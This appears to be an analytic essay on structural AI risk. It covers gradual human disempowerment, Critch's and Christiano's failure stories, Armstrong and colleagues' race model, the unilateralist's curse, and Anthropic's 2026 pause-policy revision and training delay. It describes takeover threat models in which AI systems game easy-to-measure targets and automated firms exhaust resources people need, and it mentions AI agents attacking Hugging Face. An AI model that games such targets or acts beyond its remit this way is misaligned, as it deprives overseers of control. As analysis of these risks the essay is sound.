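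Some evidence suggests that those other supports can work alone. Many countries look after people who will never be able to work, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. A defender of the argument can reply that people who cannot work have relatives who vote and pay taxes, and that Norway had built its democracy before it found oil. The disagreement is therefore about whether institutions that developed while states needed their citizens would survive once states no longer needed them. Oil states are only a partial guide, because they still need human soldiers and officials.

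### Who gets the money when machines do the work?

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could replace people in nearly all mental work, including the jobs they would otherwise move to. A company that kept human managers would lose business to one that didn't, so even owners who preferred people would feel pressure to replace them.

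*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) tells a story in which companies automate their management and then most of their other work. The automated companies trade mainly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow, and sell people plenty of cheap goods. Eventually they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines do not. Critch retells the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks that keep up instead of falling behind, and it ends the same way both times.

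Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to stay away.

The three versions of the story illustrate the idea but don't show that the process would be robust, since the same author chose all three endings. A company whose AI served its shareholders might still use up the water they drink, probably because its owners would receive all of its profit but suffer only a small part of the damage. Fossil fuels have caused climate change in much the same way, though no company wanted a hotter planet.

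*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes the more basic objection that losing wages is different from losing income. People own the land, buildings and companies, so if machines do all the work and keep none of the proceeds, all income goes to human owners. Even if AI systems earned money, governments could tax it and give it to people. Competition also doesn't require AI to own anything, because a person can let an AI system invest freely and still keep the profits.

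This would leave people without property dependent on those who have it, which is a serious danger, but a different one from humanity as a whole losing power. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which lost ground to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, as a warning that wealth may not preserve power. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so the example fits the critic's view at least as well.

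The critic also asks why the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves. If their AI systems were truthful, the leaders would know what was coming, and they would be few enough to make a deal. This objection is strong if AI is reliably truthful, but much weaker if AI only does what its developer approves of. A leader with an obedient AI that was good at winning elections might never think to ask it where the competition was heading.

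*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a guess that the disempowerment of everyone despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Andrew Critch gave a 50% chance that humanity gradually gives up control and dies out as a result. Neither figure comes from a model or data, so the gap between them mostly reflects how little evidence there is.

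### Goals that are easy to measure

The fourth step resembles an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who points out in *What failure looks like* (2019) that trial and error works best when success is easy to measure. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime, but also by making crimes harder to report. A company can raise its profits by making better products or by manipulating its customers. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies, so it will make people much better at hitting measurable targets, including in ways they never wanted.

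At first, people would notice that a target had gone wrong and change it. As systems became more complicated, people would need AI to find and fix the problems, and that AI would also be working towards something easy to measure. Christiano calls the result "going out with a whimper". There might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

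Societies have long had bad targets, and courts, journalists and rival companies can expose them. AI could also check whether crime had really fallen. Whether these checks would be enough depends on how well AI systems can pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano presents the problem as one for a world that has failed to build AI that tries to do what people intend, so his scenario involves misalignment. This supports the critic's view that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power.

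### Would people notice and resist?

A natural reply to the fifth step is that a healthy part of society can correct an unhealthy one. If AI leaves people without wages, for example, the state can tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make people even more dependent on the state. The government would gain power over people by paying their income, and they would lose some influence over it because it would no longer need their taxes.

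Companies can also use their wealth to weaken the rules that restrain them, as tobacco companies did for decades. But this feedback loop doesn't necessarily run out of control. Suppose people lose 10% of their influence over society, and every loss leads to a further loss *g* times as large. The total loss is 10% × (1 + *g* + *g*² + …), or 10% ÷ (1 − *g*). If *g* is 0.5, the losses level off at 20%, but if *g* is 0.9, people lose all their influence. The argument depends heavily on how large *g* is, and nobody has measured anything like it.

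Resistance would reduce the harm. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that scenarios of gradual decline include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition". People organise, strike and change their minds, and technologies have often developed differently as a result. The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss protest and explain why AI might weaken it, for instance by helping a state predict unrest and stop it early. But they don't estimate whether the resistance or the pressure would be stronger, so Jedlička is right that the outcome they describe is only one of several.

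Resistance could also do damage. A bank can fail because its customers wrongly believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks expectations about AI could likewise cause major social conflict before the technology does what people fear.

Culture may be the hardest case, because it affects what people want. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that someone who loses a job or a vote can tell that something is missing, while someone whose tastes and values have slowly changed may feel no loss. The critic in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects the problem to correct itself, because people whom AI products exploit will visibly do badly and others will copy those who are doing well.

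The correction works only if people can still recognise when they are doing badly. But if a theory treats contentment as a sign of capture, it could be used to condemn any cultural change. Most people in rich countries now want to choose their own spouse, and few would call that a loss of control just because their ancestors wanted something else. To avoid this, the theory needs a measure that doesn't depend on current tastes, such as health, loneliness or how easily people can leave a service they say they want to leave.

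### Is losing influence a catastrophe?

People can be glad not to have direct control, as most airline passengers are. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. The critic in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, arguing that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake because people are often selfish and incompetent.

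Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. In relative disempowerment, people may live at least as well as they do now, but most of the economy serves purposes they didn't choose. Nearly everyone would call the first outcome a catastrophe. The second may be one too, depending on whether people could still change course. Airline passengers can complain, choose another airline or vote for stricter safety rules, but people who had lost their influence over the economy and government would have no comparable options.

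A gradual decline may give people time to respond. The critic thinks this is a reason to work on sudden dangers first, because society will understand slow ones better once they begin. That is sensible if people's power to respond stays the same in the meantime. The central fear in *Gradual Disempowerment* is that this power will shrink, since workers who have already lost their economic importance can't effectively threaten to strike.

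A slow process can also end suddenly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which one abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until something it could once have survived causes a collapse. For example, years of forged videos might destroy trust in the news while cyberattacks weakened the banks, and then an ordinary financial crisis could make society collapse.

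Accumulative risk differs from gradual disempowerment, in which the economy might still be growing at the end. Malicious people also play a larger part in it, since forgers and hackers do much of the damage. A government worried about accumulative risk would have good reason to pursue them, but would also need to do more, because the collapse would not depend on any one of them.

### Are these risks mostly theoretical?

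Stein (2026) writes in *How are AI agents used?* that structural risks from AI agents "are mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised". His examples include many financial agents causing a bank run by withdrawing money at once, and agents flooding emergency telephone lines meant for people. He examined 177,436 publicly available tools that let AI systems read data, analyse it or act on it. Tools for taking action, such as editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. But software development accounted for 90% of downloads, so agents had only begun to be used in most other work.

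Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which happened after Stein's remark. Better monitoring at one company would probably have stopped it, so it isn't an example of structural risk and doesn't refute him. His remark also covers only agents. AI more broadly already influences what people read and whom companies hire, though researchers still disagree about how much harm this does.

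More direct evidence may come from studying how people use chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real use and suggests how small effects could become large ones. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If the teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, the same will become true of more and more of the economy. This link between individual chats and whole societies is still a hypothesis.

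Kulveit and colleagues suggest some ways to detect a decline, such as tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes. Wages might be a poor warning sign, because in a simplified model they present, wages rise at first as AI makes people more productive, then collapse before machines have taken over every task. Rising wages would therefore not show whether their theory is right. A critic could fairly ask them to say in advance which figures, by which year, would show they were wrong.

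### Does structural language excuse the powerful?

Some researchers distrust the word "structural" because it may suggest that nobody is to blame for a harm that nobody could have prevented alone, a conclusion companies would presumably like. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the same difficulty in government, which he called "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result.

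Thompson argued for judging each person in an organisation by their own contribution, taking into account what they knew and whether they could have acted differently. He rejected blaming whoever is in charge, because that can punish people for things they neither knew about nor controlled, and blaming the whole organisation, because that lets everyone in it off lightly. At an AI company, an executive who sets an impossible release date, a manager who cuts the tests to meet it and an engineer who stays silent would each be responsible for something different.

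People in this position often say that if they hadn't done it, somebody else would have. In the earlier example, ten developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. If one stops, the yearly chance of at least one disaster falls from about 9.6% to 8.6%. The developer can truthfully say that stopping would leave most of the risk in place, but if the disaster would kill a million people, stopping would still save about 9,000 lives a year on average. The excuse works only if another developer would step in and take the same risk, and a developer that claims this should have to give evidence for it.

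Structural language can also place more responsibility on powerful organisations. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) object that public debate blames individual users for the harms of AI. People argue about whether thanking a chatbot wastes electricity, while companies decide how large the models and data centres will be. A short warning that a chatbot can make mistakes leaves users to find the errors in confident, persuasive answers. Maitra and colleagues compare this with climate change, where talk of personal habits has distracted from laws and industry. They don't excuse users who deliberately do harm, and they accept that lawyers, for example, should check their court filings.

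The effect of structural language depends on whom it draws attention away from. Shifting attention from a pupil to a company that designed a misleading product helps readers see who can fix the problem. If the company then blames competition, that explanation needs to include someone else who can fix it.

### Responsibility without malice

In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the philosopher Iris Marion Young imagined Sandy, a single mother who must leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Sandy can't find another she can afford within reach of her job, and the one she finally chooses requires a deposit she doesn't have. Her landlord and the letting agents have treated her decently and obeyed the law, yet she and her children may become homeless.

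Young thought that looking for a culprit would not help Sandy. Blame makes sense when a particular person did something wrong, but many people contribute to structural injustice by following normal rules. She argued that all of them share a responsibility to change the situation, which they can do only by acting together. How much each must do depends partly on their power, how much they benefit, and how easily they can organise with others, so a housing minister has to do far more than a tenant who happened to rent the last cheap flat.

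On this view, we can expect more of the head of an AI company than of a chatbot user without proving that the head is malicious or even careless. But Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to Young's book, found a weakness in the idea that this responsibility is only forward-looking. If people have a duty to change an unjust situation and do nothing for ten years, it seems right to blame them for failing in that duty. Otherwise they could ignore it forever without doing anything wrong. With Nussbaum's correction, someone who was not to blame for creating a structural risk can be blamed for leaving it alone.

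Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies at the University of Cambridge, argued in the BBC article *Agents of Doom* (2021) that a small number of governments, militaries and companies produce most of the world's catastrophic risk. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and very few companies can train the most capable AI models. If he is right, describing these risks as something "humanity" is doing to itself hides the fact that most people have had no say in them.

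A small number of actors can also be misleading. A 2017 count linked 100 fossil fuel producers to 71% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since 1988. Most of those emissions came from customers burning the fuel, so the figure counts a driver's exhaust as the oil company's emissions. That is reasonable for asking who could most easily change the energy supply, but less so for asking who benefited from it. A structural problem can also involve only a few actors. For example, two countries with nuclear weapons may each be unable to disarm safely alone. But two countries, or ten companies, should be able to reach an agreement more easily than ten million users.

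This raises the question of who should write the agreement. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, warning that commercial competition could make the dangers worse. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier developer, that companies in democratic countries commit to common rules, and that the United States and China coordinate. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to believe that Amodei is sincere but still thinks he should not decide. His company, Anthropic, was then winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

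Karpf objects particularly to the evaluators. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because the government requires it and can impose large fines. Evaluators who are there with a company's permission, and who earn much less than its staff, may hope to work for the company one day. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the energy company's fraud.

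Karpf also says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. That is a reason to examine them closely, but it doesn't show that they are bad, since a rule can help both a company and the public. Karpf's stronger point follows from Amodei's own view that competition can push well-meaning companies into taking dangerous risks. If that is right, a company with good intentions still can't be relied on to judge how fast it should go, and someone outside the race has to be able to stop it. Governments are not entirely outside the race, because they want their own countries' companies to win.

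If a company rushes only because its rivals do, it should want a rule that slows everyone equally. If it lobbies against every such rule, it helps maintain the competitive pressure it blames. Its position on a single bill proves little, because it might oppose a badly written law for good reasons or support one that mainly hurts its competitors. Its lobbying record over several years is better evidence of whether it means what it says, and people can judge that record without knowing its executives' private motives.

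## Competition among well-meaning developers

Even if all AI developers mean well, they can cause a disaster, because how careful each can be without falling behind depends on what its rivals do. Two simple models show how this could happen. In the race model, teams knowingly accept danger because they fear losing to one another. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, every team tries to avoid danger, but one of them misjudges it.

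### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

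Every team in the model gives its own success a value of 1 and a disaster a value of 0, so no team wants a disaster. The value it gives a rival's success depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. If enmity is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own; if it is 0.5, half as much; and if it is 1, no more than a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is 0.1 ahead. If both take full precautions, the leader wins and there is no disaster. But with an enmity of 0.5, that outcome is worth only 0.5 to the follower. The follower can win instead by cutting its safety to just under 0.9, and a 90% chance of success is worth about 0.9. The leader can get back in front with a small cut of its own, and then the follower can cut a little more. This continues until the leader's safety is down to 0.2. To win from there, the follower would have to go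 below 0.1, so winning would be worth less than 0.1 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, so the follower gives up, leaving an 80% chance of disaster.

The same reasoning gives a general formula, where *s* is the leader's safety, *d* is its lead and *e* is the enmity. The follower can win by setting its safety just below *s* − *d*, and winning would then be worth roughly *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower gains nothing by overtaking if *s* − *d* is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. So the most safety the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake is its lead divided by the enmity, or full safety if *d*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for races in which everyone knows everyone's capability.

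| Enmity, with a lead of 0.1 | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0% |

Both teams do badly by their own standards. With an enmity of 0.5, the race ends with an expected value of 0.2 for the leader and 0.1 for the follower. If both had taken full precautions, the leader would have had 1 and the follower 0.5, five times as much each. An agreement to do so would benefit both, but the follower could cheat by secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.9. Neither team can safely rely on such an agreement unless it can check what the other is doing.

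### The effect of thinking badly of rivals

In this model, the danger comes from teams believing their rivals are bad. Armstrong and colleagues sum this up as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." The teams in the bottom row of the table take full precautions only because they don't much mind losing. They are no more skilled than the teams in the top row, and no more afraid of a disaster.

Competition among well-meaning developers complicates the division into good and bad actors. A developer that trusts itself and distrusts its rivals has high enmity, meaning that it considers a rival's win much worse than its own. If a rival thinks the same way, each will cut precautions to keep powerful AI out of the other's hands. Each will then see the other cutting precautions and conclude that its distrust was justified.

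High enmity can be justified, but it has the same effect on safety whatever the reason for it. If a rival really would use powerful AI to enslave people, its success might be almost as bad as a disaster, and it could be right to accept a large risk to beat that rival. Enmity can also have nothing to do with morality, because a team that only wants the profits will also prefer its own success.

More rivals also make this kind of race more dangerous, because the leader is likely to have a smaller lead. Suppose the enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Going from two teams to five then reduces the average lead from a third to a sixth and raises the risk of disaster from 67% to 83%.

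More surprisingly, the risk can rise when teams know more about capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both capabilities. A team that knows the race is close has a strong reason to cut precautions, whereas a team that knows nothing has less reason to because it might win without doing so. This seems to favour secrecy, but Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

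The model assumes a single race with one winner, in which precautions always slow developers down and only the winner's precautions matter. In practice, AI companies release new systems every few months, so they can learn from failures, and one company can overtake another. Precautions can also help a company by making its products more reliable. The model's percentages are therefore not reliable estimates of how likely an AI disaster is. But the basic result, that close rivals who fear each other's success take few precautions, should hold wherever being first is very valuable and precautions take time.

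### When one misjudgement is enough

Even developers with no enmity can do harm. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some step alone. In the 1850s many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. The landowner Thomas Austin did so in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

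Suppose ten well-meaning teams are each deciding whether to release a model that is in fact too dangerous, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one team makes this mistake is about 40%. In general, if *n* teams each err with probability *p*, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The same arithmetic applies when many people have access to a weapon, but here no team intends harm.

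Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Sensible bidders allow for this by bidding less than they think the item is worth. Similarly, a developer that finds that it is the only one willing to release a model should suspect that it has made a mistake.

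The calculation assumes that the teams make independent errors, that each acts on its own judgement, and that one release is enough to do the harm. If all ten relied on the same faulty test, they would be right or wrong together, and the risk would be 5% instead of 40%. Real developers are probably somewhere in between. One release is clearly enough if a company publishes a model's weights, but a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers.

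Voting would help a great deal if the errors were independent. If the ten teams released the model only when at least six were in favour, the chance of a wrong release would be about three in a million. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest sharing evidence, or deferring to existing laws and customs. But the curse applies to agreements too, because a single member can sometimes block one. If all ten teams have to join a good agreement to slow down, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the agreement has a 40% chance of failing.

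Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own advice, which is that many people we now admire ignored what those around them thought. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that acting alone has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues suggest in reply to their own objection that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential, so the curse happened to push them in the right direction. The second reply is less comforting for AI companies, because commercial competition already pushes them towards early release and the curse pushes the same way.

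### The argument for a careful leader

A well-meaning developer might respond to all this by trying to stay in front, on the grounds that others would do worse there. Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends a position close to this one. Laid out in full, the argument needs six premises:

1. Other developers will build powerful AI whether or not a particular careful company does.
2. How dangerous that AI is depends heavily on how people build it.
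3. The company is more careful than those who would lead without it.
4. Being at or near the front lets it make AI safer, through its own models and its influence on rivals and laws.
5. These benefits outweigh the harm it does by speeding up the race.
6. It will stay careful even when this threatens its position.

If all six claims are true, the company should stay at or near the front. The first is hard to deny because there are several capable developers, although each of them can cite the others as its reason for continuing.

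In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) focuses mostly on how people build AI. He rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts this. He argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If so, even the most careful company in a fast race could be far too careless.

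A company will find it hard to judge whether it is more careful than its rivals. If five developers each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, though all five may be sincere. The belief also sets them against each other, since it gives each a reason to think a rival's victory would be worse than its own. Outsiders with access to all five could compare them much better than the developers themselves could.

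Amodei tries to influence rivals through what he calls a "race to the top". By this he means showing that a responsible practice is possible and making rivals want to copy it. He insists that he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He tells people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in it. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

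There is some evidence for this. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 on how it would handle catastrophic risks, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar ones within months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted such policies. They say the policies have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Some of these companies might have written policies without Anthropic's example.

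The race model can include a race to the top if developers regain part of the ground they lose to safety work, for instance because it attracts better staff. If they regain half, a lead of 0.1 is as good as a lead of 0.2, and with an enmity of 0.5 the risk falls from 80% to 60%. They would have to regain 80% to bring the risk down to zero. Amodei is therefore right that such rewards can counteract a race to the bottom, but they have to be very strong to stop one.

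Amodei also admits that while leading gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the strategy draws others into a race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as well as a race towards better safety practices. Because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate", he doesn't consider the safety gains worth the acceleration. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks the example has less influence from there.

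Settling the dispute requires knowing how much influence a company would lose by dropping back, and how much that would slow the field. A company has little reason to lead if rivals would adopt nearly all of the same practices from it in second place. Nobody seems to have measured either effect. There is better evidence on whether a company will stay careful under pressure, because Anthropic publicly faced several versions of that choice in 2026.

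### A promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became dangerous in certain ways, for example by helping people make biological weapons, the company had to have suitable safeguards in place. If it couldn't do that in time, it would pause. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea and later led the revision of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the idea relied on companies finding it embarrassing to fall short, not on ironclad promises.

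On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, one that nobody can solve alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen. The policy also separates the safeguards that Anthropic will maintain whatever others do from the more demanding ones that it recommends to the whole industry.

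Under the new policy, Anthropic still commits to delays in two situations. If it has a significant lead, it will hold back a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with similarly capable models can already make such a case, it will delay until it matches them. It makes no commitment to delay in a close race with even one careless rival. The race model predicts the least safety in this same situation, because a leader can only be as careful as its lead allows.

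In the race model, whether stopping alone makes things worse depends on which rivals remain. The earlier example had a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5. If the leader irrevocably committed to full precautions, its single rival would win with a safety level just under 0.9. The risk of disaster would fall from 80% to about 10%, and even the leader would be better off, with its expected value rising from 0.2 to about 0.45. But if the leader had two equally capable rivals, they would drive each other's safety level down to zero. Anthropic's reasoning holds only in the second case. Anthropic does have several serious competitors, but the model leaves out the possibility that a pause might alarm governments into restraining all of them.

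Williams and Freund think a pause might have done that, by credibly signalling that the company took the danger seriously. They still view the revision mostly favourably. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. The old policy had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because doing so could trigger a very expensive pause.

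The promise had always had an exception. A footnote in the original policy, quoted by Williams and Freund, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent safeguards. By 2026 the policy's main argument concerned the behaviour of other companies, including ordinary competitors.

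Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition in its announcement, saying that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had reached a danger level, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone. It cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". But Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Amodei had admitted a week before the revision that the company struggled to balance safety with profits, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

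None of this requires bad faith, but the revision counts against the premise that a careful company will stay careful when caution threatens its position. Embarrassment can't hold a company to a standard it is free to rewrite, and Anthropic rewrote its own before the hardest requirements took effect. Williams and Freund also fear that if rivals copied the promise because Anthropic made it, they may now copy the retreat and leave out the new reports.

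### Asking for a way to slow down

In July 2026, employees of competing AI companies warned in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" that process. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

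By September, 1,386 people had signed, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". These developers' own account of their situation largely matches the race model.

The letter is also some evidence against high enmity, at least between American companies. People who thought a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster would be unlikely to sign a joint statement with its chief scientist. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another developer, valued the letter for creating common knowledge, meaning that each signatory now knows the others are worried too. That should make agreement easier, since a company is less likely to suspect a trick when a rival proposes a limit. But signing required little, because the letter asked for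 tools that would allow a slowdown and did not commit anybody to one.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing for slowing down now because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned against treating the attack as one company's failure, since Anthropic and others had had similar, less severe incidents, and he wanted every developer to "act as if" it had happened to them. High-reliability organisations treat near-misses this way, whereas enmity encourages developers to take a rival's accident as proof that the rival shouldn't win.

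Amodei proposed three steps, but Anthropic committed itself to only one, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Common limits on speed would require the rest of the industry to take part and, for legal reasons, the government to help. Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. Their quick agreement suggests that they would accept a limit that bound everyone, but it does not prove what they would do once the limit began to cost them money.

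### "Not a safe AI company"

A coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

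More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026). The signatories ranged from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares to Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop faster, and they presumably agree on little about what should happen next.

The statement's claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is unfair if it refers to the February revision, which the company announced and explained at length. Williams and Freund make a better complaint, that Anthropic had for years let people believe its promise to pause was firmer than it was.

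The statement accurately accuses Amodei of warning about a danger while racing towards it, and he wouldn't really deny it. But this doesn't show that he is insincere, because in the race model a leader that dreads a disaster will still race if its rivals are close behind. The statement also calls the company's attempt to gain power "reckless". That is fair only if the risk is unjustified, which depends on the argument for a careful leader rather than on Amodei's motives.

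A reputation for safety attracts talented people who would refuse to work for a company they thought careless, and their work speeds up the race. That is a reason to single out Anthropic, even though the statement itself says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and the race would continue if Anthropic closed. Amodei says that job candidates can push companies to behave better. If so, a public statement telling candidates and investors not to trust Anthropic puts the same kind of pressure on Anthropic.

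### A six-week delay

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage, moved from November to January, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then. It wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to this kind of work. No incident had forced the decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

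The best evidence in Anthropic's favour is that it delayed even though the February policy didn't require a delay in a close race. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it.

The effect on the world looks much smaller. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so much of the progress that would have gone into the new model can still happen.

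Both descriptions can be right, because Amodei was measuring what his company would lose, and Lifland was measuring how long the danger would be delayed. A developer acting alone may give up weeks of its lead to delay the danger by days, which is a bad trade even for a company that cares only about safety. But the estimate leaves out some benefits. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a serious security flaw, the benefit could be large even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

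Anthropic also said that it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Amodei wants a law requiring every developer to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days. AI now does part of the work of building better AI, so such a wait slows each step. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if developers observed it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model from Lifland's group and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by about four months. They point out that four months is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped to gain by slowing down.

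Häggström (2026) is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe option was to stop. After reading the November essay, he revised the lower speed from 50 to 85.

Amodei answers that stopping is neither possible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland agrees that a race with China limits how long the United States can slow down alone, but he would still pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown and, if the talks failed, resume as slowly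 as possible. The choice between these positions depends largely on how China would respond, and on how much worse each country thinks the other's victory would be than a race that could easily end in disaster.

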